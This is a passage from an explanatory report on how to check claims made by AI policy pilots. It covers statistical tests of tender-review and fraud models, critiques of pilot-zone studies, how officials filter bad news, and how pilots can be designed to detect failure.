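A ministry that doubts a pilot report usually cannot repeat the pilot, but it can ask what an outsider would need in order to check each claim. The table lists five kinds of claim, from easiest to hardest to check, with the fraud model as the example.

| Claim | Example | What an outsider needs |
|---|---|---|
| Activity count | Twelve districts use the model | A list of the districts and a few visits |
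| Accuracy | The model is right 95% of the time | A definition of "right" and a sample of claims that other inspectors have judged |
| Benefit to the public | The model saves money | Costs and recoveries, with and without the model |
| Absence of harm | The model has wronged nobody | A search for wrongly stopped payments, including those of people who never complained |
| Effect of a rule on behaviour | Caseworkers who must explain each stopped payment take more care | Observations before and after the rule, and in places without it |

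### Counts and accuracy

Officials falsify activity counts, as the sham investment projects in Suning showed, but an inspector can catch this by visiting the address. Claims that use vague terms are harder to check. Xinhua reports the planning agency's figure of over 80% AI "penetration" in key industries without defining the term, so a steelworks run largely by AI and one with a single AI camera might count equally.

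An outsider can test a system's accuracy by running it again on the same documents, but someone first has to define accuracy. A system in Guangzhou that looks for unlawful or exclusionary terms in tender documents has reviewed 4,100 projects with 95% accuracy, according to Chen Zeyun's newspaper report *广州招投标系统有了“智慧大脑”* (2026). The 95% could mean that 95% of the clauses it flagged were unlawful, that it flagged 95% of the unlawful clauses, or that 95% of all its checks gave the right answer.

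If accuracy means the share of all checks a system gets right, even a useless system can score well. Zhejiang province uses AI to help evaluate bids for water projects. Ji Wenlei (2026) reports in *AI评标，如何守住裁量边界* that, for one river project, the system compared each bid with 122 requirements and was 99.9% accurate. Suppose one bid in ten breaks a single requirement. Ten bids then involve 1,220 checks, and the right answer to 1,219 of them is "complies". A program that always answered "complies" would be 99.9% accurate and would never catch a faulty bid. The Zhejiang system may be far better than that, but readers can't tell from the percentage alone.

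### Benefits, harm and behaviour

Claims about public benefits, harm and the effect of a rule are easier to inflate because their terms are often loosely defined, the events that would disprove them can be rare, and the agency or its supplier usually holds the data.

The government of Wujin, a district of Changzhou, announced in 2025 that AI had made bid evaluation over 60% more efficient and cut human error by 90%. The time saved is easy to check, but the error figure depends on what counts as an error and on who counted errors before the system was introduced. Even if both figures are right, residents benefit only if the district ends up with better or cheaper roads and buildings.

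Rare harms are hard to rule out. If the fraud model wrongly stops one payment in every 1,000 claims, a pilot covering 500 claims has a 61% chance of including no such case, and the city could truthfully report that it found no harm. In a national system with ten million claims, the same model would wrongly stop 10,000 payments.

The benefits office and the supplier hold the records that could show their own claims are wrong. The office counts a wrongly stopped payment as an error only if it reopens the case, so the error goes uncounted if the claimant gives up. The supplier keeps the model's logs and has its own interest in a good report.

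When a pilot tests a rule, the outcome of interest is often something people did not do. If platforms must label AI-generated images, they can easily count the labels, but nobody can know how many AI-generated images are unlabeled without searching for them. The number of labels could double because platforms complied more, or because users posted twice as many AI images.

### Hefei's tender model

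Hefei, the capital of Anhui province, has one of the AI pilot zones. In 2024, its public trading centre and the AI company iFLYTEK developed a large language model for public tenders. Among other tasks, the model reads public bodies' invitations to bid and flags clauses that unfairly exclude some firms. For example, it flagged a tender for repairing outdoor walls that demanded a qualification the rules generally prohibit requiring for such work.

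Xinhua's *Across China* (2026) reports that the system had audited about 36,000 tender documents since the start of 2025 and flagged 3,264 questionable clauses. Human experts later reviewed 657 project cases and unanimously adopted the model's conclusions in 599 of them (91.17%).

Experts usually agreed with the model in the cases they reviewed. If the trading centre had picked the 657 cases at random, the agreement rate for all comparable cases would probably be between 89% and 93%. Xinhua does not say how the centre picked them. If it chose straightforward projects, the experts might have agreed less often on the rest.

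Agreement is also weaker evidence when the experts see the model's answer first. In one lift purchase, the model produced its report in 15 minutes, a job that typically takes five experts three and a half hours. The panel then examined the report and approved all its conclusions. Experts who start from a finished report may accept points they would not have made themselves and overlook what the report leaves out.

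In Zhejiang, experts also have a reason not to disagree with the AI. The average gap between the experts and the AI in one pilot project was only 5.1%, over 75% smaller than before the AI's help, so it was previously above 20%. Ji Wenlei adds that officials review large deviations and enter them in supervision and credit records. The gap may have shrunk because experts judged more carefully, or because they did not want to be on record as outliers. Zhejiang has already used independent judgements to label the system's training material. Two experts judged each item separately, and a third settled any disagreement.

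The largest gap in the Hefei figures concerns the documents that the model did not flag. The model flagged 3,264 clauses, so at least 32,700 of the 36,000 documents had no flagged clause. If experts would accept 91% of all the flagged clauses, about 2,980 of them are genuine problems. The published figures would be the same whether the documents contain 3,300 genuine problems, of which the model found 90%, or 9,000, of which it found a third.

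The figures also do not show what human reviewers would have found in the same documents. The planning agency said in May 2025 that AI evaluation of bids in Anhui had reached the level of seasoned experts. The agency may have unpublished tests, but an adoption rate cannot support that claim. In February 2026 the agency and seven other departments called for AI to cover key parts of the tendering process nationwide by the end of 2027.

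The model also looks for collusion between bidders. In a tender for a sewer pipeline, it found 456 matching passages, 101 identical images and 44 shared typos in two bids that the firms had supposedly written independently. Anyone with both bids could easily check this case by counting the matches again.

Local officials credit such alerts with helping to solve 324 collusion cases. If that number fell next year, firms might be colluding less, or they might have learned to rewrite their bids to avoid the alerts. Ji Wenlei notes that bidders may study an AI system's preferences and use AI to write bids that match those preferences.

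### The rule of three

Hefei could check for missed problems by asking experts to look for unlawful clauses in just 300 of the unflagged documents, chosen at random. If the experts found none, the city could say with 95% confidence that the model had missed problems in fewer than about 1% of the unflagged documents.

The calculation starts from the opposite assumption, that the model missed something in exactly 1% of them. Each document in the sample then has a 99% chance of being clean, and the chance that all 300 are clean is

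0.99^300 ≈ 0.049,

or just under 5%. A clean sample would therefore be surprising if the miss rate were 1%, and more surprising if it were higher. For a sample of n documents, the highest miss rate p that remains plausible satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

When p is small, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A clean sample of 100 documents puts an upper bound of about 3% on the miss rate, and a clean sample of 3,000 lowers that bound to about 0.1%.

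According to Chen Zeyun, checking a tender document by hand in Guangzhou used to take several hours. At four hours each, 300 documents would take 1,200 hours, or six weeks for a team of five. That is little work for a system on its way to national use. If the same experts also checked 300 documents without knowing which ones the model had flagged, the city could compare the model with human reviewers as well.

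The check would work only under certain conditions:

- The draw must be random. If officials choose the documents, the arithmetic does not apply.
- The experts must be able to find the problems. If they notice only half, a clean sample of 300 limits the miss rate to about 2%.
- The model must stay the same. After a major update, the city would need a new sample.

A sample with some misses is also informative. If the experts found problems in six of the 300 documents, the best estimate of the miss rate would be 2%, with a plausible range of about 0.7% to 4.3%. At 2%, the model would have passed about 650 faulty documents. A ministry could then judge whether the time saved was worth that many misses.

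Rare harms require much larger samples. To rule out that the fraud model wrongs as many as one claimant in 1,000, inspectors would need to check about 3,000 claims carefully and find no errors. Complaint counts cannot replace this check because they depend on who complains.

### How researchers compare zones with other cities

A sample can show how well a system works, but it cannot show what a whole pilot zone has achieved. Academics have tried to measure this with a method called difference-in-differences. They calculate how much an outcome changed in the zones and subtract the change in places without one:

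effect = (zones after − zones before) − (others after − others before)

Ji Dingyun, Liu Shuyu and Ma Xinxiao (2026) studied whether AI helps companies use their capacity, using 40,409 yearly observations of companies listed on China's stock exchanges from 2010 to 2024. They defined capacity utilisation as a company's sales as a percentage of the most it could achieve with its assets and staff, and the average was 69.4%.

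Suppose, using invented averages, that utilisation rose from 69.0 to 70.5 in zone companies and from 69.5 to 70.28 in the others. The zone companies gained 1.5 points and the others 0.78, so the estimated effect of the zones is the difference, 0.72 points. Ji, Liu and Ma found the same figure using a regression that makes this comparison while allowing for each company's permanent characteristics, events that affected all companies in a given year, and factors such as company size and debt. An effect of this size is about 1% of average utilisation and less than a tenth of the standard deviation across observations.

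The method assumes that zone companies would have changed at the same pace as the others if there had been no zones. Nobody can observe this, but researchers can check whether the two groups changed at the same pace before the zones began. Ji, Liu and Ma found no significant difference in those years. They also assigned zones to companies at random 500 times, and these random assignments rarely produced an effect as large as the one they had found.

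However, their margin of error is probably too small. They allowed for repeated observations of the same company, but the government chose cities, not companies. If a large car factory opens in a zone city, many local suppliers benefit at once, and they count each supplier as separate evidence. Ren Xianjing and Wang Feng (2025) allowed for such links within cities in their study of the zones and still found a significant effect. Ren and Wang list 18 zones approved by November 2021, one more than the vice-minister counted that December.

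Ji, Liu and Ma also use location in a zone as a measure of AI use, although this measure shows only the city where a company is registered. A company registered in Beijing might run its factories elsewhere and might not use AI in them.

### Why most studies report gains

Most of the published studies report benefits from the zones. Luo Yaping and Wu Jianxian (2026) found a rise of at least 5.84% in "new quality productive forces", the official term for growth led by advanced technology. *Artificial intelligence policy and urban resilience* (2026) reports a 0.038 increase in a resilience index across 283 cities. Researchers have also credited the zones with more youth entrepreneurship, and *Enterprise AI applications and stock price crash risk* links them to a lower risk of sudden falls in share prices.

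Some of these gains may be real, because the zones bring money and attention. But a city needed a strong AI industry to become a zone, so zone cities may have grown faster anyway. Difference-in-differences removes permanent differences between cities, but not the advantage that cities with many AI companies gained when demand for AI took off after 2019, whether or not they became zones.

Researchers have tried to correct for this problem. *Leveraging artificial intelligence policy for inclusive and sustainable youth entrepreneurship* limits the comparison to provinces that have at least one pilot city, and the gain remains. This helps with differences between provinces, but the pilot city is often the strongest one in its province. Ren and Wang used the number of telephones per 100 people in 1984 to predict which cities would get a zone. They argue that old telephone lines cannot directly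 affect how companies behave today. But cities with many telephones in 1984 were probably richer, and their companies may differ for that reason.

The comparison cities may also change because of the pilot. Bai Yang and Qiu Zirui (2024) studied an older programme of smart-city pilots in 217 cities and found that polluting industries moved to neighbouring cities outside the programme. If a factory that emits 10 tonnes of pollution moves from a pilot city to a comparison city, emissions fall by 10 tonnes in the first and rise by 10 in the second. The method then gives an estimated reduction of 20 tonnes, although total pollution has not changed.

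With so many studies of the zones, some of the reported gains are probably false. If researchers test 20 outcomes that the zones did not affect, they should expect one to look significant by chance at the usual 5% level, and that result is easier to publish than the other 19. Nobody seems to have measured how much this affects research on the zones.

Researchers can also write their predictions after seeing the results. *Artificial intelligence, green innovation efficiency, and public health benefits* (2025) finds that the zones raised two measures of companies' green innovation efficiency by 0.017 and 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1. Three of its seven hypotheses predict no effect on financing limits, revenue and operating costs, respectively, and the text introduces each with the regression result that confirms it. A prediction written after the result cannot fail, and stating the criterion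 in advance would prevent this. The study also names Nanjing as a zone city, which is not on Ren and Wang's list. If it counted Nanjing's companies as zone companies, its estimates are less reliable.

### What the studies measure

The outcomes in these studies are mostly figures that commercial databases hold for listed companies, such as patents, sales and assets. Some stand in for things that the databases do not contain. Ren and Wang measured "green governance" with 28,004 yearly observations from 2015 to 2023. A company earns good marks for things such as an environmental certificate, an award or having an environmental philosophy, and bad marks for things such as fines and accidents. With three good marks and one bad, it scores

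(3² − 3 × 1) / 4² = 0.375,

which is the median score. The zones raised the average by 0.031. A fourth good mark would lift the median company to 0.48, so the average gain is about what would result if three companies in ten earned one more good mark. A company can earn one by stating an environmental philosophy, whether or not it cuts its pollution.

The green innovation study also provides only indirect evidence of the public health benefits in its title, which it infers from lower pollution without testing anyone's health.

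A known weakness of patents as a measure is that companies can file many that are worth little. The evidence on this is fairly favourable to the zones. Ren and Wang found a rise in invention patents but no significant change in the utility-model and design patents that companies can obtain more easily. *Artificial intelligence policy and the distortion of green innovation* reports that the industry ministry's pioneer zones reduced low-value green patenting.

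Even a reliable finding that patents rose is weak evidence that an AI rule worked, because a zone combines subsidies, computing centres, talent schemes and rules, and the studies estimate their combined effect. Hangzhou refunds half the price of companies' new research equipment, according to Ren and Wang, so more inventions there could be a result of the subsidy. Evaluating a rule on fraud models would require a different measure, such as the number of honest claimants who lost payments, which is not in a database of listed companies.

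The studies could still help a ministry decide where an industrial policy might work, although their results differ. Luo and Wu found larger effects in cities with freer markets and stronger technology, which suggests gains would be smaller in cities without these advantages. Ji, Liu and Ma also found larger gains where markets were freer, but they found larger gains inland than in coastal provinces.

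### Null and negative results

Many null results appear in studies with favourable headlines. Ji, Liu and Ma found no significant gain in capacity utilisation among state-owned companies or companies with weak corporate governance. The green innovation study found no significant rise in spending on AI software. A ministry that read only the abstracts could miss some of these results.

*人工智能如何驱动劳动力再配置？*, by Chen Ying, Chen Ziqi and Gong Xiyan, gives a clearer warning. It uses a national household survey from 2016 to 2022, which let the researchers follow workers and not only listed companies. They found that the zones moved workers from services into manufacturing, especially younger workers and those with strong digital skills. Labour within services then became less efficiently distributed. Manufacturing may have gained, so this does not mean that the zones did harm overall. But the science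 ministry's social experiments were meant to record this kind of effect on jobs, and the researchers found it with survey data that did not depend on the cities' own reports.

Ji, Liu and Ma also describe a failed AI system in their introduction, a case they took from a regional news website. A glass company in Longkou, Shandong province, spent 20 to 30 million yuan (about $3 million to $4 million) per production line on AI cameras to inspect its products. Reflections from the glass interfered with the cameras, which misjudged more than 12% of the items, and staff had more checking to do than before.

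## How bad news is lost between the city and the ministry

A city that compares its AI system with the old way of working may get an unwelcome result. The ministry learns of it only if several offices in turn keep it in the accounts they write for the next. Each account is usually shorter than the one before, because nobody in a ministry can read what every inspector in every pilot city wrote.

### Four offices, four drafts

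Suppose inspectors in the city with the fraud model check 1,000 claims that the model flagged and 1,000 that they chose themselves. They find 50 frauds in the first group, 60 in the second, and 12 payments that the model wrongly stopped. The wording in this table is invented, but each office would have a reason to prefer its own version.

| Who writes | Draft | What has gone | Why the writer prefers it |
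|---|---|---|---|
| The bureau that ran the pilot | "The model uncovered 50 frauds. Its accuracy needs further work." | The inspectors' 60 frauds and the twelve payments | It chose the system |
| The city leader | "The city uses AI to detect benefit fraud and is improving the model." | The 50 frauds | The pilot belongs to the leader's record |
| The province | "Several cities now use AI to check benefit claims." | The need for improvement | It endorsed the city's application |
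| The ministry | "Pilot cities have shown that AI improves fraud checks." | Any sign of doubt | It launched the programme |

The first three drafts contain nothing false, but the fourth is wrong, and its author cannot know this because the comparison was left out at the first step.

Each office may consider itself fairly honest. But if each of the four passes on two failures in three, independently of the others, only (2/3)⁴, or about 20%, get through all four. If each passes on 19 in 20, about 81% get through. Real offices are not independent, and a bureau may not write down a failure if it expects the city leader to cut it from the report.

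### Reviewers who share the city's interest

The province is supposed to catch what the city leaves out. In *The Institutional Logic of Collusion among Local Governments in China* (2010), the sociologist Zhou Xueguang explained why such checks often fail. Collusion here means that a local government and its immediate superior, which should be supervising it, cooperate to get through an inspection from above. A county answers for what its townships do, so a problem found in a township is also a problem for the county. The county therefore has reason to warn the township of an inspection and help it prepare its records.

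Zhou attributes this more to how the system works than to dishonest individuals. Because local conditions vary, lower levels have to bend the rules to carry out uniform central policies, and their supervisors know it. Strong rewards and penalties then give both levels more to lose by admitting a shortfall, so stricter targets can produce more collusion.

Some of this bending is useful to residents, which makes it harder to condemn. If the fraud model makes many mistakes, a sensible city might quietly have a caseworker recheck every claim before stopping a payment. Claimants are better off, and the province doesn't want to object. But the city then reports the caseworker's good results to the ministry as the model's, and another city that adopts the model without the caseworker will get worse results.

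### Subordinates who write what the boss expects

Reports can also lose bad news even when the person reading them wants the truth. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), the economist Canice Prendergast models a manager who cannot measure a subordinate's work directly and so compares the subordinate's report with what the manager already knows. Because agreement looks like competence, a subordinate who has some idea of the manager's opinion will shift the report towards it, and the manager loses the independent information the subordinate was supposed to supply.

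In a simplified example, the inspectors' comparison shows that the model finds 10 fewer frauds per 1,000 claims than they do. The head of the bureau heard at the launch that it would find 20 more. An official who is unsure which figure to trust and wants to seem competent reports the midpoint, 5 more. If the city leader also expects 20 more and the bureau head makes the same compromise, the bureau head reports 12.5 more, and the city leader is told that the model does better than the inspectors when the comparison found that it does worse.

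In the model, stronger rewards do not easily solve this problem, because a subordinate with a lot to gain gathers information and then distorts it. One with nothing to gain may not bother to gather it. Prendergast concluded that an organisation that wants honest reports may have to accept weaker incentives to work.

Conformity requires only that a subordinate can guess what answer the superior wants, while collusion requires two offices that both want to hide something from a third. Guessing is easy in an AI pilot because every official who writes a report knows the State Council's targets for AI use.

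### What one prefecture passed up and what it held back

Officials rarely leave a record of what they chose not to report, but Pan and Chen (2018) had one for *Concealing Corruption*. In 2014 somebody leaked the emails of the Communist Party's propaganda department in a prefecture in south-central China, which they call J. Prefecture. Part of the department's job was to watch the internet for public complaints and report them to the province. Pan and Chen could compare the monitoring reports it sent to the province with those it kept inside the prefecture.

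From January to November 2014 the department recorded 1,412 complaints and sent 590 of them, or 42%, to the province. The share was different for complaints that accused officials of wrongdoing, such as embezzlement or violence, and it depended on which officials they accused:

| Accused of wrongdoing | Complaints | Sent to the province | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prefecture government | 78 | 17 | 22% |
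| Counties with ties to prefecture leaders | 187 | 71 | 38% |
| Other counties | 136 | 68 | 50% |

A county had ties if at least two of the prefecture's 14 top Party leaders came from there or had worked there. (The article's text gives 31% for the prefecture government, but 17 of 78 is 22%.)

The low share for the prefecture itself is the firmer result. It held when Pan and Chen controlled for other possible reasons for sending a complaint up, such as how common the issue was, how angry the post was and whether only the province could solve the problem. In the same analysis, the gap between the two groups of counties was statistically significant only at the loose 10% level.

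The complaints the province received were real, but the department distorted the picture by leaving others out. It also worded its summaries carefully. Of 643 monitoring reports written between 2012 and 2014, only 20 described the public mood as negative, and all 20 softened this with phrases such as "tending toward the negative". Pan and Chen point out that the department still followed the letter of its instructions because it reported regularly.

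The department's head depended on the prefecture's leaders for promotion, not on the provincial propaganda department that received its reports. The science bureau that reviews its own city's AI zone has the same problem.

The province could have found most of the omissions. About 84% of the complaints were on websites that the prefecture had no power to censor, and most stayed online. Pan and Chen infer that the province was not looking very hard for them. Since the early 2010s, the central government has opened more direct channels, such as apps for reporting corruption, but provinces still relied mainly on reports from the level below.

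These emails come from one department in one prefecture, and the province may have learned more by telephone. But the prefecture does not look unusual. Pan and Chen compared the Party ranks of its leaders and their provincial superiors, and found the same pattern in 45 of 54 randomly chosen prefectures.

A failed AI pilot is less dangerous to an official than an accusation of theft, so officials probably have less reason to hide it. But it is much easier to hide, because few people outside the benefits bureau would ever know that the bureau had compared two sets of 1,000 claims, whereas a villager who has lost land can post a complaint.

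### The Green GDP trial

Bad news can also reach the central government and go no further. In March 2004 the State Environmental Protection Administration and the National Bureau of Statistics began a project to calculate "Green GDP", which is ordinary GDP minus the estimated cost of environmental damage. Ten provinces and municipalities did pilot work in 2005, according to the project's official report, *China EEA Report 2004*. Qiu reported in *China's green accounting system on shaky ground* (2007) that the government was considering using the method to rank local governments.

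Local leaders would care about Green GDP, which subtracts pollution losses from output, because it can lower their province's measured growth. Suppose a province's output grows from 100 to 110 in a year while its pollution losses rise from 3% to 5% of output. Its GDP grows 10%, but its Green GDP grows only 7.7%, from 97 to 104.5, which is enough to move it well down a national ranking.

The pilot's first results, published in September 2006, showed that pollution had cost 511.8 billion yuan (about $68 billion) in 2004, or 3.05% of GDP. Some provinces and municipalities then threatened to leave the pilot, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *China's Policy Impasse*. The threat was serious because the researchers could not calculate the figures without local cooperation, as Wang Jinnan, who led the technical work, explained in AsiaNews' *Local authorities and central bureaucracy against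 green GDP*.

In March 2007 the statistics bureau asked the environmental agency to withhold the next set of green GDP results from the public and use them only as a reference for policymakers, according to an agency source cited in China Daily's *Green GDP shown the red signal* (2007). By July the report on 2005 had been "indefinitely postponed". It showed larger losses than the year before and would have been the first to give the loss for each province, according to Reuters' *Green GDP report "indefinitely postponed"* (2007).

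People involved disagreed about why publication stopped. Inter Press Service reported Wang as saying that the statisticians feared how provincial governments would react, and Wang told The Washington Times (2007) that local officials had pressed the government to stop publication. Xie Fuzhan, the head of the statistics bureau, said the term "Green GDP" was not internationally accepted, and some Chinese economists thought the methods too crude for public use. Ma adds in *After green GDP, what next?* that no other country published official figures of this kind.

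The technical objections were reasonable, since it is hard to put a price on a polluted river. But they applied just as much to the 2004 figures, which the government had published with fanfare. The new figures, however, were worse and named the provinces. Most of the direct testimony about provincial pressure comes from Wang, who wanted the project to continue, so it is uncertain how much weight to give it.

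Policymakers could in principle still read the unpublished results, but nobody outside government could ask a province why its losses were so high, and a later minister could ignore the figures without consequence. The project had also given the pilot places a veto over its own data. An AI pilot does the same if it relies on the volunteer city to supply the benefit records.

### Sponsors who have already decided

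A sponsor can dislike failure even when it does not control anyone's promotion. Ettelt and colleagues interviewed 31 officials, researchers and local managers about the English health and social care pilots of the 2000s. The researchers evaluating personal budgets presented draft findings that the budgets were less cost-effective and harder to run than officials had expected, and some people in the room refused to believe them. The minister had already announced the national roll-out, and the Department of Health issued a 40-page brochure that, in the researchers' view, glossed over the problems.

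The trial of home monitoring equipment followed a similar course. In December 2011 the department published "headline findings" before the researchers had published theirs. It listed falls in emergency admissions and deaths, left out the researchers' caveats and added savings estimates that the research had not produced. The prime minister, David Cameron, called the trial "a huge success". In a 2012 article the researchers did report fewer deaths and hospital admissions among people who used the equipment, but in a cost analysis published in 2013 they concluded that it was not a cost-effective addition to usual care.

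Outside researchers ran this evaluation and could publish in the *British Medical Journal*, so the negative finding is public. It arrived more than a year after the government had publicly committed itself. The Treasury had asked for rigorous trials at the start, but Ettelt and colleagues found little sign that it followed up the results, so apparently no office was responsible for reconsidering the decision.

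Ettelt and colleagues see this as confirming the psychologist Donald Campbell's 1969 argument that politicians commit themselves to a policy before they test it, so a failed test looks like their own mistake. The researchers chose their three cases with the department's help, which probably favoured well-evaluated programmes. A pilot with a weaker evaluation would provide even less evidence to counter a sponsor's preference.

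In their study of the Chinese innovation district, Meng and colleagues distinguish trials meant to find mistakes from trials meant to confirm a direction the government has already set. They found that the second kind became dominant once the district had national status. That sequence works only if the people who designed the national stage learned of the local failures.

### What a favourable report is worth

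A favourable report is worth less when failing pilots also produce them, and Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much of its value the four offices could remove. Start with a rule that has a 50% chance of working, and let pilots of a working rule report success 95% of the time. If f is the share of failing pilots that reach the ministry as successes, then after one success report

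chance that the rule works = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × f).

If f is 20%, the answer is 83%. Four offices produce roughly that f when each passes on 19 of every 20 failures it receives. If f is 80%, as when each office passes on two of every three, the answer is 54%. The table shows the same calculation for 40 pilots of different rules, half of which work.

| | f = 20% | f = 80% |
|---|---|---|
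| Working rules reported as successes | 19 | 19 |
| Failing rules reported as successes | 4 | 16 |
| Success reports that are right | 19 of 23 (83%) | 19 of 35 (54%) |
| All failure reports | 17 (42.5%) | 5 (12.5%) |
| Failure reports that are right | 16 of 17 (94%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |

If a ministry believes it is in the first column but is actually in the second, it will adopt sixteen bad rules while expecting four. This error would come on top of ministries' tendency to credit a policy with gains that came from a favourable site.

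Cities whose rules work cannot prove it to a ministry that knows it is in the second column. Suppose a bad rule does twice as much harm nationally as a good one does good, so the ministry should adopt a rule only if its chance of working is above two-thirds. With f at 20%, a single success report is enough. With f at 80%, the ministry would need five success reports and no failures. Those reports would also have to be independent, and they are not if one province reviewed them all. Honest reporting therefore helps the officials who run good pilots.

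The few failure reports that get through deserve close attention. Even with f at 80%, one failure report should lower the chance that the rule works from 50% to 20%, and it would take about eight success reports to raise it back to 50%. A ministry that dismisses one failure among nine reports as an outlier is probably making a mistake.

### A legal duty to report

By contrast, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes the reports a legal requirement. Article 57 requires member states to set up AI regulatory sandboxes, in which a firm develops and tests an AI system under a regulator's supervision before selling it. When a firm leaves, the regulator rather than the firm writes an exit report on the activities, results and lessons, according to *AI regulatory sandboxes* by the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator.

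However, the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, may read the exit report only if the firm agrees, according to the text of the Act on ai-act-law.eu. The report can be published only if both the firm and the regulator explicitly agree. Authorities that later check the product must count the report in the firm's favour to speed up approval, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman.

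A firm with a bad report therefore has a strong reason to refuse access. Suppose ten firms leave a sandbox, six with good reports and four with bad ones. If all six firms with good reports agree to share them but only one of the others does, 86% of the reports the Commission reads are good, when the true share is 60%. This is the same kind of loss as in J. Prefecture, except that the law openly permits it to protect firms' secrets and persuade them to take part.

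The annual report fills part of the gap. The EU's 2024 AI Act requires each national authority to report every year to the Board and the Commission's AI Office on how its sandbox is working, including incidents, lessons learnt and any changes it recommends to the Act. The authority must publish the report or a summary online. Because the report must cover incidents, leaving them out amounts to saying there were none, and a journalist or a rejected applicant can challenge that. Officials in Brussels also don't decide the promotions of the people who write the report. A Chinese pilot zone's yearly summary, by contrast, has no prescribed contents and no public readers.

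The authority still reports on a sandbox that it runs itself, and may want it to look useful. It also competes with other authorities for firms. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) warns that firms might deliberately choose less stringent sandboxes. An authority that publishes frank reports could lose applicants to a neighbour whose reports are less frank.

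It is not yet known whether the system works. Member states originally had until 2 August 2026 to set up a sandbox. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the deadline to 2 August 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The law also allows the AI Office to open its own sandbox. The Commission opened a consultation on the detailed rules in December 2025, with a draft that requires public annual reports, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft implementing regulation on artificial intelligence*, but it had not adopted the rules by April 2026.

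The delay also means that a country's first report on how the rules worked in its sandbox may come after firms have to obey them. Under the 2024 text, the first annual report is due one year after a sandbox opens, so a country that opens its sandbox on the last day of the new deadline would report in August 2028. The Act's obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that decide on access to essential services, apply from 2 December 2027, eight months earlier.

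## Designing a pilot that can show failure

A duty to report failures achieves little if the pilot could not have detected one. Seven choices that designers make before a pilot starts largely determine whether it can detect failure. Each choice closes one way for a bad measure to get a good report but leaves another open.

| Choice | Distortion it removes | Distortion it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A stated question | Officials change the pilot's purpose once results come in | The question may miss what matters to residents |
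| Pre-stated criteria for success and for stopping | Officials pick whichever figure looks best | Somebody may set the bar so low that anything passes |
| Sites drawn by lot from eligible places | Rich or ambitious cities put themselves forward | The eligibility rule may already exclude ordinary places |
| A comparison group | The pilot takes credit for national trends | Pilot sites may still try harder than the others |
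| Ordinary budgets | Cities buy a good result with extra money | Leaders can still add attention, which costs little |
| Enough sites and time | Luck looks like an effect | The product may have changed by the end |
| Publication fixed in advance | Officials shelve or trim a bad report | A minister can still put a cheerful summary on top |

A pilot question is useful if the answer could be no, as with "Do inspectors find more fraud per 1,000 claims when the model picks the claims than when the inspectors pick them?" Officials could answer "What value could the fraud model bring?" without saying whether the model worked.

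A ministry can keep pilot budgets ordinary by giving each site the same funding it would later give every city, and have the sites log the hours the supplier's engineers work. A measure that only needed extra help in its first months may fail under these conditions. If the ministry suspects this, it can give half the sites start-up support and see whether they still do better after the support ends.

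### Writing down what would count as failure

A pre-stated criterion is a test of success or failure fixed in writing before results are known. The inspectors' comparison in the city with the fraud model, 50 frauds per 1,000 claims for the model against their own 60, shows what it adds. The standard error of that gap is

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000 + 0.06 × 0.94 / 1,000) ≈ 0.010,

or about 10 frauds per 1,000 claims. Allowing two standard errors either way, the model could plausibly find anything from 30 fewer frauds than the inspectors to 10 more. The bureau that bought it could therefore object that the test does not prove the model worse, and it would be right. Inspectors would need to check about 8,000 claims in each group to detect a true gap of 10 four times out of five.

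Suppose the city had written beforehand that it would keep the model only if it found at least 20 more frauds per 1,000 claims than the inspectors did, the gain the bureau head heard about at the launch. The same data rule out a gain that large, so the model would have failed, whether or not it was worse than the inspectors.

The criteria also need a rule for harm, such as stopping at once if the model wrongly halts more than five payments per 1,000 flagged claims, and a rule for results that fall in between. They should also state how often officials may look at the data. If officials test a measure that has no effect five times as results come in, using the usual 5% level, and declare a difference at the first significant result, they will wrongly declare one about 14% of the time. Trial designers address this by fixing the number of looks in advance and requiring stronger evidence at the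 early ones.

Subgroups offer another way to avoid concluding that a pilot failed. In November 2023 Amsterdam's city government told its council about a study of the city's Top600 programme for repeat offenders (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023). Researchers had found no sign that participants reoffended less than a control group. The letter passed on the researchers' remark that the programme might still work for some people, such as those it could motivate to change, a group they had not examined separately. That may well be true, but the same could be said of almost any programme. If the designers name the subgroups in advance, a later reader can't go looking for one that did well by chance.

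### Why a single city teaches little

In a site lottery, the ministry publishes a list of eligible places, decides how many it needs and draws them in public. The places not drawn become the comparison group.

Suppose ten cities are eligible and the ministry draws five. The number of possible draws is

10! / (5! × 5!) = 252.

If the measure does nothing, each city would have got the same result whether or not the ministry drew it, and the lottery only decided which cities were called "pilot". The strongest result the pilot could produce is for the five pilot cities to rank as the top five. Only one of the 252 possible draws picks those five cities, so the probability of this happening by chance is 1/252, or about 0.4%. No result from this pilot can rule out chance more firmly than that.

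If the ministry picks one pilot city at random out of ten, a useless measure has a one in ten chance of landing in the city with the best results. With two pilot cities there are 45 possible draws, so the chance that they are the top two is 2.2%. With three there are 120, and the chance that they are the top three is 0.8%. Data on a million benefit claims from a single pilot city would not solve this problem, because that city may also have a new head of inspection, or the police may have broken up a fraud ring there the same year.

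Small pilots are even worse at showing that something does not work. If a measure improves results by one standard deviation, the typical amount by which cities differ from the average, a pilot with five cities in each group would detect the improvement only about 29% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes 17 cities in each group, or fewer if the cities have good records from before the pilot. So a ministry that sees "no significant difference" across ten cities should conclude that the evidence is inconclusive, not that the measure failed.

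Some AI measures can be randomized within a single city, which is much easier than randomizing across cities. A city can assign claims by lot to either the fraud model or inspectors and have thousands of cases within months. This shows whether the model works in that city, and repeating the test in a handful of cities drawn by lot can then show whether it works elsewhere. A rule that binds every platform in a city can't be randomized this way, so the ministry needs many cities to test it.

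A lottery among cities with a core AI industry above 5 billion yuan, the science ministry's threshold for its zones, would not show how a policy works in the rest of the country. If drawn cities may refuse, keen cities will again be overrepresented. The ministry can limit this bias by comparing all the drawn cities, including those that refused, with all the eligible cities that were not drawn, although refusals will then make any real effect look smaller.

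### The British Copilot trials

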